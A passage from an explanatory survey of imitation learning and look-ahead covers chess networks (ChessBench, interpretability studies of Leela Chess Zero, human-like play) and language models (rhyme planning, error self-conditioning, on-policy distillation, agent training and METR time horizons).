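The amount of data therefore accounts for about half of the clone's disadvantage against the network trained on action values, and for all of the difference between that network and the one trained on state values. The clone remains about 250 Elo points weaker than the action-value network, so it would score only about 20% in a match between them.

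Ruoss and colleagues attribute the clone's weaker play mainly to information missing from its training labels. A best-move label does not show how much better that move is than the alternatives. The researchers suspect that most of the gap would close if the clone learned Stockfish's probabilities for all the moves, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that the value networks use more computation per decision, since they run once for every legal move and the clone runs only once.

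The clone learned the rules of chess without anyone stating them. Its top-ranked move was legal in 99.6 per cent of the puzzle positions.

### Won games that never end

The action-value networks had a weakness in completely won positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an advantage in pawns. Ruoss and colleagues gave all such positions a win percentage of 100, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same label. In one game against a human player, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five.

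This was not a mistake according to the network's labels. But the network receives only the current position and has no record of the plan it has begun, so on each move it may choose the start of a different mate. Every position along the way is rated 100 per cent, yet the game may never reach checkmate. A game can be drawn if the same position occurs three times, and a long game also offers more chances to blunder. If each extra move carried a 1 per cent risk of a blunder that gives up the win, forty extra moves would carry a risk of about 33 per cent.

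A discount factor, like the one in the shop example, would distinguish the two mates. At 0.99 per move, a mate in three is worth 0.970 and a mate in five 0.951. Ruoss and colleagues instead had Stockfish, the original planner, finish the game. When the network rated its top five moves above 99 per cent, they checked this with Stockfish and let it choose among the five.

Cloning would not have avoided the problem, because its best-move labels came from the same win percentages, with ties between mating moves broken arbitrarily.

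The weakness may also help explain why the largest network was rated 2895 on Lichess against people but 2299 against programs. People tend to resign hopeless positions, so the network doesn't have to finish them. Other explanations are that the two groups' ratings are on different scales, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely.

### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

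Playing strength does not show whether a network finds strong moves by calculating what follows or by recognising familiar patterns. The best evidence about calculation comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network's *policy head* gives a probability for each legal move, and its *value head* predicts the result of the game. The search uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to judge the positions it reaches. It visits promising moves more often, and the engine plays the most visited one.

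Training adjusts the policy head to predict how the search distributed its visits. If $N(x,a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$ in position $x$, the loss for that position is

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(x,a)}{\sum_b N(x,b)}\,\log\pi(a\mid x)$$

For example, if 600 of the search's 800 visits went to a knight sacrifice, the policy should give that move a probability of 0.75. This is cloning with a planner as the demonstrator. The label contains more information than a single best move, because the other 200 visits show which alternatives were worth considering.

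Ruoss and colleagues included a Leela network in their tournament. Using only its policy head, it reached a rating of 2292, about the same as their largest network. This is consistent with their suspicion that clones do better when trained on a full set of probabilities, although the two networks also differed in design and training data. When the same Leela network searched through 400 simulated continuations before each move, it reached 2858. Searching during play therefore added 566 points, even though the network had already been trained on the results of search.

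In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a Leela network without its search. The network had learned from search records produced by an earlier network, so its training was consequence-blind. It is a 15-layer transformer that processes the 64 squares in parallel, with a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each square at every layer. This let the researchers look for signs of future moves in the activations of particular squares.

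The test positions had to be hard to solve by pattern recognition. Of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, about 22,500 were kept because the stronger Leela network solved them and a weaker one could not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Such positions can be used to test whether the stronger network represents the rook's arrival on h4 when it chooses the knight move.

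Their first experiment used *activation patching*. They altered a puzzle slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the strong network's choice changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran the strong network on the original puzzle, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered version. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

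The researchers also traced how this information travels. An *attention head* is a component that passes information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passes it from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. Some other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about what that piece could do after the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions.

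Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent using activations from an untrained copy of the network.

The patching and connection-cutting experiments show that the network uses information about a later move, which the classifier alone could not establish. Together the experiments are good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but they don't show how common it is in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply went to the square where the first move had landed, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, and the results were weaker in the other puzzles. The look-ahead also can't be credited to cloning alone, because the policy head shares most of the network with the value head,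 which learns from the results of games.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as planning requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles where the network gave two good first moves roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. This suggests that the later consequences of both moves affect the choice.

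Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh, counting both players' moves. The mechanism varied with the kind of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the line ended in checkmate and the opponent first captured the piece that had just moved. Another head was more active in long lines without a mate. The same patterns recurred at different distances ahead, which suggests something more general than a separate rule for each move.

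Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and proposes testing networks on chess with slightly different rules. Such a test would resemble outcome devaluation. If giving checkmate now lost the game, for example, a planner given the new rule would avoid the rook move to h4, while a network with fixed habits would still play toward it.

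### Winning moves that do not reach the output

Even when look-ahead works, the network may play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each of Leela's layers into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. They found many "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not.

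The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles whose first move the network missed, using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, who had kept only puzzles that the network solved. The complete network also had to continue each puzzle correctly once the first move was played for it. Most of the missed moves were sacrifices, and in 68 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. In nearly all cases, the value head rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the policy head chose.

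Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on unsolved puzzles and found much the same signs of look-ahead as in solved ones, which suggests that a breakdown in look-ahead does not explain the failures. A classifier could still predict the third move from the activations with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Cutting the same single connection in layer 12 still made the winning move less likely.

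They then found that the early and middle layers tend to favour attacking moves, and the late layers moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this caution was responsible, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that reducing threats counted for less. This change, known as *steering*, recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a more general collection of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 gained and 129 lost. Adjustments in random directions had much less effect.

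The steering experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the failure, but the figure of 71.7 per cent probably overstates how often the network had found the right answer and then rejected it. The same adjustment also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive can produce the right answer even if the network had not found it earlier. The late layers greatly improve play in whole games. A player that uses the moves from the next-to-last layer has a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the complete network.

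Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network was only reproducing a cautious demonstrator by running the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move, so the loss would have favoured the sacrifice if these positions had been in the training data. The data probably did not include them, and in the positions it did contain, caution was usually the better policy. The network seems to have learned this general preference for caution and applied it even where the demonstrator would have found the winning sacrifice.

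This makes foresight harder to judge from either a network's moves or its internal workings alone. An observer who saw only the moves would wrongly conclude that the network had missed a mate in two. Someone who had found the look-ahead inside it might have wrongly predicted that it would play the sacrifice.

### Training for play without a search

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that visit counts describe a good way to divide up a search, which is not quite what a network needs if it must choose a move without searching. They also raise the familiar problem of distribution shift, since the training games came from a player that searched, while a network without search plays less well and so reaches different positions.

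Their remedy was on-policy training. They took a newer Leela network and had it play against itself without any search. After each move, reinforcement learning adjusted the probability of that move according to

$$A(s,a)=\big(1-v(s')\big)-v(s)$$

Here $v$ is the expected score of the player whose turn it is, $s$ is the position before the move, and $s'$ is the position after it. If the player expects 0.50 before the move and the opponent expects 0.42 after it, the player's expected score has risen by 0.08, to 0.58, and the move becomes more likely.

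Without a safeguard, such training soon concentrates probability on a few moves, and the network stops playing others. The researchers therefore added a penalty for nearly eliminating moves to which the original network gave substantial probability. The penalty is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)$ between the original policy and the new one. If the original network gave a move a probability of 0.3 and the new one gives it 0.003, that move adds about 1.4 to the penalty. The more usual KL penalty exchanges the two policies, and the same move would add almost nothing to it.

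They compared this penalty with others over 2,000 training steps. They also trained a control network to predict puzzle solutions, which is ordinary cloning on a narrow set of positions. The table gives selected results, all obtained without search.

| Network | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cloned from search | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play, with the penalty above | 94.7% | 62.2% | +16.6 |
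| Self-play, with a bonus for varied moves | 94.9% | 62.3% | −5.8 |
| Cloned further on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258.0 |

Self-play added only 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3. Miłosz and colleagues caution that this result came from the best of many configurations, each run only once. By comparison, an actual search added 566 points to the Leela network in the earlier tournament.

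In most of the newly solved positions, the original network had come close to choosing the right move. At 71 per cent of the positions where it chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice. Self-play corrected about 41 per cent of the errors in which the right move already had a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 in which it had less than 0.05. Miłosz and colleagues had conjectured that learning from results could restore winning moves that the late layers demote. This pattern is consistent with their conjecture, but they did not examine the network's internals to check.

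The control network's results are a reason to be cautious about using puzzles to measure foresight. It solved more puzzles than any other network in the study, including hard ones it had never seen, but lost 730 of 1,000 games against the network it started from. Miłosz and colleagues again attribute this to distribution shift. Puzzles always have a winning move to find, unlike most positions in a game. For the same reason, the puzzle solutions that Sandmann and colleagues recovered by steering do not show that the steered network would win more games.

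The original network also did worse when mate was further away, finding 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 92.6 per cent of mates in three and 58.0 per cent of mates in five. This agrees with Cruz's finding that traces of later moves are fainter, although a longer solution also gives a network more chances to make a mistake.

### Copies of human players

Human demonstrators leave only the moves they played, without the visit counts available from a search. The best-known network trained to copy human moves is Maia, presented in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Its designers wanted it to match the moves of people at different skill levels, including their mistakes, rather than to play well. Maia learned from 12 million games and chooses its moves without search. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that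 Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human decisions.

Strong players calculate, but networks trained to copy them have not needed their own search, at least to predict their moves. Using only its learned policy, the system Allie, described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicted human moves better than Maia and the language model GPT-3.5.

A network that copies strong players by sampling moves in proportion to their choices also reproduces their lapses. If 60 per cent of strong players find the right move at each of five critical moments in a game, a network that samples independently will find all five only about 8 per cent of the time, whereas one that always plays the most popular move will find them all. But if only 30 per cent of players find the right move and most of the others agree on a wrong one, always playing the most popular move guarantees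 an error that a search could detect.

The Allie project built versions for each of these approaches. One sampled moves from the learned policy, adapting to the opponent's level, and another always played the policy's top move for a player rated 2,500. Two more added a tree search. One used 50 simulated continuations for every move, and the other averaged 50 per move but used more in some positions than in others. Over several weeks, the researchers collected 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people.

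The largest ChessBench network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games without a tree search, but its training labels came from Stockfish rather than people. Miłosz and colleagues advise against calling such networks grandmasters, because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where people have time to calculate.

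Search brings its own problem for a human copy, since it may find strong moves that no person would play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, worked on combining the two in chess, Go and other games. The general idea is to look for moves of high value while penalising departures from a policy cloned from people. If $Q$ is the value that the search assigns to a move and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise is

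$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{human}}(a\mid x)\,\exp\big(Q(x,a)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose people choose a quiet move 70 per cent of the time, a sacrifice 29.9 per cent and a bizarre retreat 0.1 per cent, and the search estimates the winning chances of these moves at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the sacrifice becomes the most likely choice at 53 per cent, while the retreat is chosen only 0.5 per cent of the time. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.02 makes the player stronger but raises the retreat to 33 per cent, which might make the play look less human.

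## Language models: human text as demonstration and long tasks as the test

While a chess network's demonstrators all play the same game, a language model's demonstrators are the people who wrote its training text, many of whom planned what they wrote. A poet may choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, and a programmer usually knows what a function should return before writing it. The finished text contains the results of that planning. A model might reproduce them token by token, either by looking ahead itself or by relying on clues in the text so far.

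### Computing something now for a later token

A transformer's activations often contain information about tokens it has not yet produced. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information for use at a later token, even though it does not help with the present one. With *breadcrumbs*, the information that helps with the present token happens to help later as well. For example, a model that reads "Melt the butter in a" can predict "pan" better if it recognises a recipe, and this information is a breadcrumb because it will also help the model predict "simmer" two lines later. The model would be pre-caching if it also added up the cooking times at this point because the recipe will end with a total.

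Both are possible because later losses also adjust earlier computations in a transformer. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$. The signal that adjusts the computation at position $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell=\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first term improves the present prediction, and the sum improves later ones. Wu and colleagues delete the sum, as in the preliminary experiment described on LessWrong, and call this myopic training. The resulting model can still use its earlier results, but it has never learned to compute anything to help predict later tokens. The *myopia gap*, the amount by which this model's loss exceeds an ordinary model's, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

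The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. At each position, a small network receives a random number $x$ and usually has to return it. With probability $p$, it must instead return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, so it does better if it calculates each one when the number arrives. Ordinary networks learned to do this even with $p=0.01$, when there is a 90 per cent chance that the network will never need a given sine. Their loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

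English text gave a much smaller gap. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design to a loss of 3.28. The myopic version reached 3.40, and a version that could use only the current token reached 5.33. Myopic training thus kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text, which suggests that a model of this size relies mostly on breadcrumbs. The myopic model was even slightly better at the start of a text, where preparation could not yet help and it could devote all its computation to the next token.

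The gap grew with size in a second series of models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the experiment measured what they lost under further myopic training. All the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which left little room to prepare for anything distant.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports training a simple predictor to read tokens up to five positions ahead from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The predictor made less use of pre-cached features than of features that served the immediate prediction. Its ability to read upcoming tokens is therefore poor evidence that the model prepared for them. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that such predictions also lose accuracy quickly with distance in ordinary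 text. Eight tokens ahead, they were no better than guessing from token frequency.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Looking ahead is more useful when a model writes a rhyming couplet, because the second line has to lead naturally to a suitable rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had decomposed the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

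The researchers tested whether the model used these features by changing their strength. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the end, since "like a starving" leads naturally to an animal. When they instead strengthened a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it did not rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. The same change at other positions in the couplet had no effect.

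This is look-ahead in the full sense, because a representation of a later word affected the choice of earlier ones. How often this happens is less certain. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method may have missed others. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model is proprietary.

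Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test that works on open models. They count a model as planning for a later token if a feature representing that token is active early, and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes something in between and removes the later token from the output. If a feature matters only just before its token appears, they count the model as improvising.

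They gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" seem to have jointly selected it. The search covered enough features to recover at least 60 per cent of each prediction, so it could have missed a plan in the features it left out.

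The same model did plan in some programming problems. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so a correct program contains the index 1 near its end. A feature for "1" was active well before the model reached that index, when it was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. In other cases the model improvised, sometimes on the next token.

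Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about small models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one ending and those with the other, then added this difference at a single position. Without steering, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering worked in nearly every model that could already rhyme well.

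Such a result does not show that a model chose its rhyme early, because the model could look back at the end of the first line when it needs a rhyme, and steering at that line's last word would change what it finds there. Ma and Rui tested this by patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the most effective layer switched the second line to the other rhyme in 63 per cent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though a classifier could read the coming rhyme from their activations at that position. Those models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui patched the first line's last word.

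The information at the line break was therefore present in all three models, but only one of them used it. Ma and Rui found that five attention heads carried it in Gemma-3-27B and together produced 57 of the 63 per cent. However, they used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent across them.

Maar and colleagues have other evidence that avoids this problem. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models for the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing indicated that the line came from a poem. The remaining words had evidently made a rhyming end more likely. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's results if a model uses the first line's ending throughout the second line without choosing a particular final word in advance.

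### Scale, pretraining and later training

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied a much shorter task, choosing between "a" and "an", in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the article depends on the word after it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the largest model's features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and multiplying such features by five helped models that had failed. The interventions hardly affected cases that needed "a", presumably because a model can get these right by default.

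In a similar counting task, some models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, but the answer did not influence their choice of the verb before it, and they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen call this influence on earlier words *backward planning*, and they found little of it in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, and steering could switch it to a new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. But the words it wrote under steering led to the new rhyme no better than its original words did. It mostly wrote the second line without planning for a rhyme. As the line neared its end, features marking that point made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound. In a few couplets, however, features represented a short phrase such as "in the night", so the largest models may plan over a few words.

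How far ahead a model computes also depends on what it has to produce. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before an output mainly concerned the next few tokens in models trained on artificial grammars, but contained substantial information about much later tokens in models trained to find long paths.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing their loss. Teacher forcing may delay planning further, as in the path-star task, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the true "an" before it has to predict "accountant". They expect on-policy reinforcement learning to encourage planning more, because it trains a model on the results of its own choices, but they did not test this.

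Comparing a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, with its *instruction-tuned* version gives some idea of what each stage of training contributes. Maar and colleagues tested both versions of every model except one and found that base models also prepared for rhymes, though the tuned versions rhymed better. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved the programming problems on which the tuned version improvised. On problems where the tuned version planned, the base version also planned, but with less success. However, their sample contained only problems that the tuned version could solve, and the ones that called for planning may have been harder. Both studies still suggest that predicting human text is enough to produce some look-ahead, which later training makes more effective.

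### Errors that lead to more errors

A model also has to carry out its plan, and in use it works from its own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) test execution separately from planning by giving the model the plan. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one of the words, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. The model has nothing to decide and needs no knowledge beyond simple addition.

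If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the model never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99 per cent accuracy on each step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing a task of 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which might look like stagnation on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

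In practice, accuracy did not stay constant. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5 per cent per turn. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the context and the presence of the model's own mistakes in it.

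To separate these, Sinha and colleagues gave a model a long, altered record of earlier turns in which a chosen share of its answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a flawless history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, flawless history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

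A perfect imitator of human text would behave in the same way. Suppose that careful authors, who get 1 per cent of lines wrong, write 90 per cent of the documents that contain such sums, and careless authors, who get 30 per cent wrong, write the rest. After ten correct lines, the next line has an estimated 1.1 per cent chance of being wrong. If one of the ten lines is wrong, the estimate rises to 4.7 per cent, and if three are wrong, it rises to 29.9 per cent. This inference is sound for a human document. When the model has written the lines itself, the same inference is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about an author. Sinha and colleagues give a similar explanation, that models which learned to produce the most likely continuation will continue a record of errors with more errors.

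Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. With this reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their reinforcement learning rewarded success at the task instead of a likely continuation. They may also have stopped using their earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer to them. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models that do not reason, which supports the second explanation. But ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate as errors in the history increased, and asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem either.

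Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. When models had to add up several words at once and answer immediately, DeepSeek-V3 failed with as few as four words, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. Among systems available in 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432.

These sums are much simpler than real work, and a single mistake counts as failure. Many real tasks allow a model to notice and repair a mistake, but models don't do this reliably. *ReflectPO* (2026) examines Qwen3-8B as an *agent*, a language model that acts by calling tools over many turns. Another model judged each step and found errors in 79 per cent of runs on one benchmark and 96 per cent on another. The agent often failed to recover from these errors.

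*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such errors persist. An agent that leaves a filter out of a database query saves the resulting table and later treats it as correct. Every later step can be consistent with the table and still be wrong. The paper adds that as a run gets longer, agents tend to patch whatever looks odd without going back to check their assumptions. These errors compound like those of a cloned driver, but they may be harder to detect because a wrong table can look just like a right one, whereas the driver can see the edge of the road approaching.

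### On-policy distillation

A model that has only ever continued other people's text has seen few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* supplies them. In ordinary distillation, a student model clones text written by a stronger teacher. Here the student does the writing:

1. The student answers a question in its own words, mistakes included.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives, at every position, its probabilities for the next token after what the student has written so far.
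3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If $y$ is the student's answer, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher, a common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. Suppose the student has just written a total of 47 that should be 57. It now gives a probability of 0.9 to going on with the sum and 0.1 to checking it, while the teacher gives 0.3 and 0.7. This position adds about 0.79 to the loss, and training makes the student likelier to check.

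The procedure applies DAgger's idea to text and is still a form of imitation. No one scores the final answer, and the student learns only as much foresight as the teacher's probabilities contain. The student also learns the teacher's weaknesses. If the teacher tends to follow errors with more errors, its corrections will be least useful in the answers that need them most. Corrections can even do harm when the teacher knows something that the student can't find out, as Kim and colleagues' experiments with an informed teacher showed.

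### Agents trained on expert trajectories

Developers often train agents to copy complete runs by an expert, either a person or a specialised program. Each run shows the right action at every step, but not which plausible alternatives would have been wrong. In Early Experience, a method from 2025, the agent also tries alternatives in the environment. In one version, it learns to predict what follows from each action, which gives it the beginnings of a world model. In another, a language model compares the results and explains why the expert's action was better, and the agent learns to produce both the explanation and the action.

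In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that an agent trained in this way still only reproduces someone else's judgement. Their method, ACT, trains the agent to judge actions itself. For each step in an expert's run, they sample an alternative action from the untrained agent and discard it if it matches the expert's. The agent then sees both actions in random order, reasons about them and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0.1 for a different but permissible one. Afterwards it goes through ordinary cloning and, optionally, reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves. The agent no longer compares candidate actions when it carries out a task.

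They tested this on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated shop) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first three columns show the percentage of tasks completed, and the last shows a score out of 100.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted to reason) | 50.0 | 39.3 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
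| Cloning | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Early Experience, with explanations | 86.4 | 79.1 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| ACT, then cloning | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| ACT, cloning, then reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Excluding the new ALFWorld settings, ACT improved on cloning by an average of 6.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 5.4 on a second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. On Olmo, Early Experience did much worse than plain cloning in ALFWorld, scoring 42.6 per cent against 62.6. Liu and colleagues used their own implementation of Early Experience for this comparison, and each figure is an average of only three runs, some of which varied widely.

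The most striking gain was in ScienceWorld, where Qwen3-8B scored 30.0 after ACT alone, before cloning any actions, compared with 21.9 after cloning. This suggests that learning to tell better actions from worse can help more than learning to reproduce the better ones, at least in tasks with many steps that the recordings do not cover. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the model scored higher after cloning than after ACT alone.

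ACT lies between imitation and learning from consequences. The reward measures agreement with the expert, and the agent never carries out an action, so it learns nothing new about the shop or the laboratory. It may also learn to reject an alternative that was just as good, because the method assumes that the expert is right. But the reasoning the agent writes affects which action it then picks, so training can adjust that reasoning according to whether it led to a good choice, which plain cloning never does.

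The table also shows how much reinforcement learning added to demonstrations in the same model. Cloning accounted for 36 of the 44 points gained over prompting in familiar ALFWorld settings, but only about 3 of 12 in ScienceWorld. These results don't measure imitation alone, because both Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had already been through further training before the experiment.

### Time horizons and the effect of reinforcement learning

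The best-known measure of the length of task an AI system can complete comes from METR, a research organisation that tests such systems. METR records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

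In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said they were not robust, so the lower bound from May is still the latest usable figure.

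Sinha and colleagues' formula gives a sense of how much reliability such growth requires. If failures occurred at a constant rate for each minute of human work, a horizon of 3.5 minutes would correspond to an 18 per cent risk of failure per minute, and one of 16 hours to a risk of about 0.07 per cent. A model could lower this risk by making fewer mistakes, repairing more of them or choosing better plans, and METR's horizon does not distinguish between these.

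The horizon also doesn't show how much of the ability comes from imitation. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, and developers usually then train it to imitate selected demonstrations. Sinha and colleagues note that, until recently, developers had little else for training agents. Now they can also train a model on rewards alone. This training isn't consequence-blind, and a model gets more reward if it recovers from its own mistakes. Current frontier models have gone through all of these stages, so a 16-hour horizon reflects their combined effect.

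The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1 is closer to a clean test, since the two models share a starting point. But they were trained differently and R1 was also allowed to write out its reasoning, and V3 did better when it could reason first. A clean test would compare a base model with a version trained further on demonstrations and a version trained further on rewards, giving all three the same long tasks, tools and room for reasoning.

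Even then, the source of the demonstrations would need to be checked. If they came from another model that had been trained by reinforcement learning, a student trained only to imitate them might still manage long tasks well, because its demonstrator had learned from consequences. Similarly, Leela's network could play without a search after training on search records that contained the results of planning.
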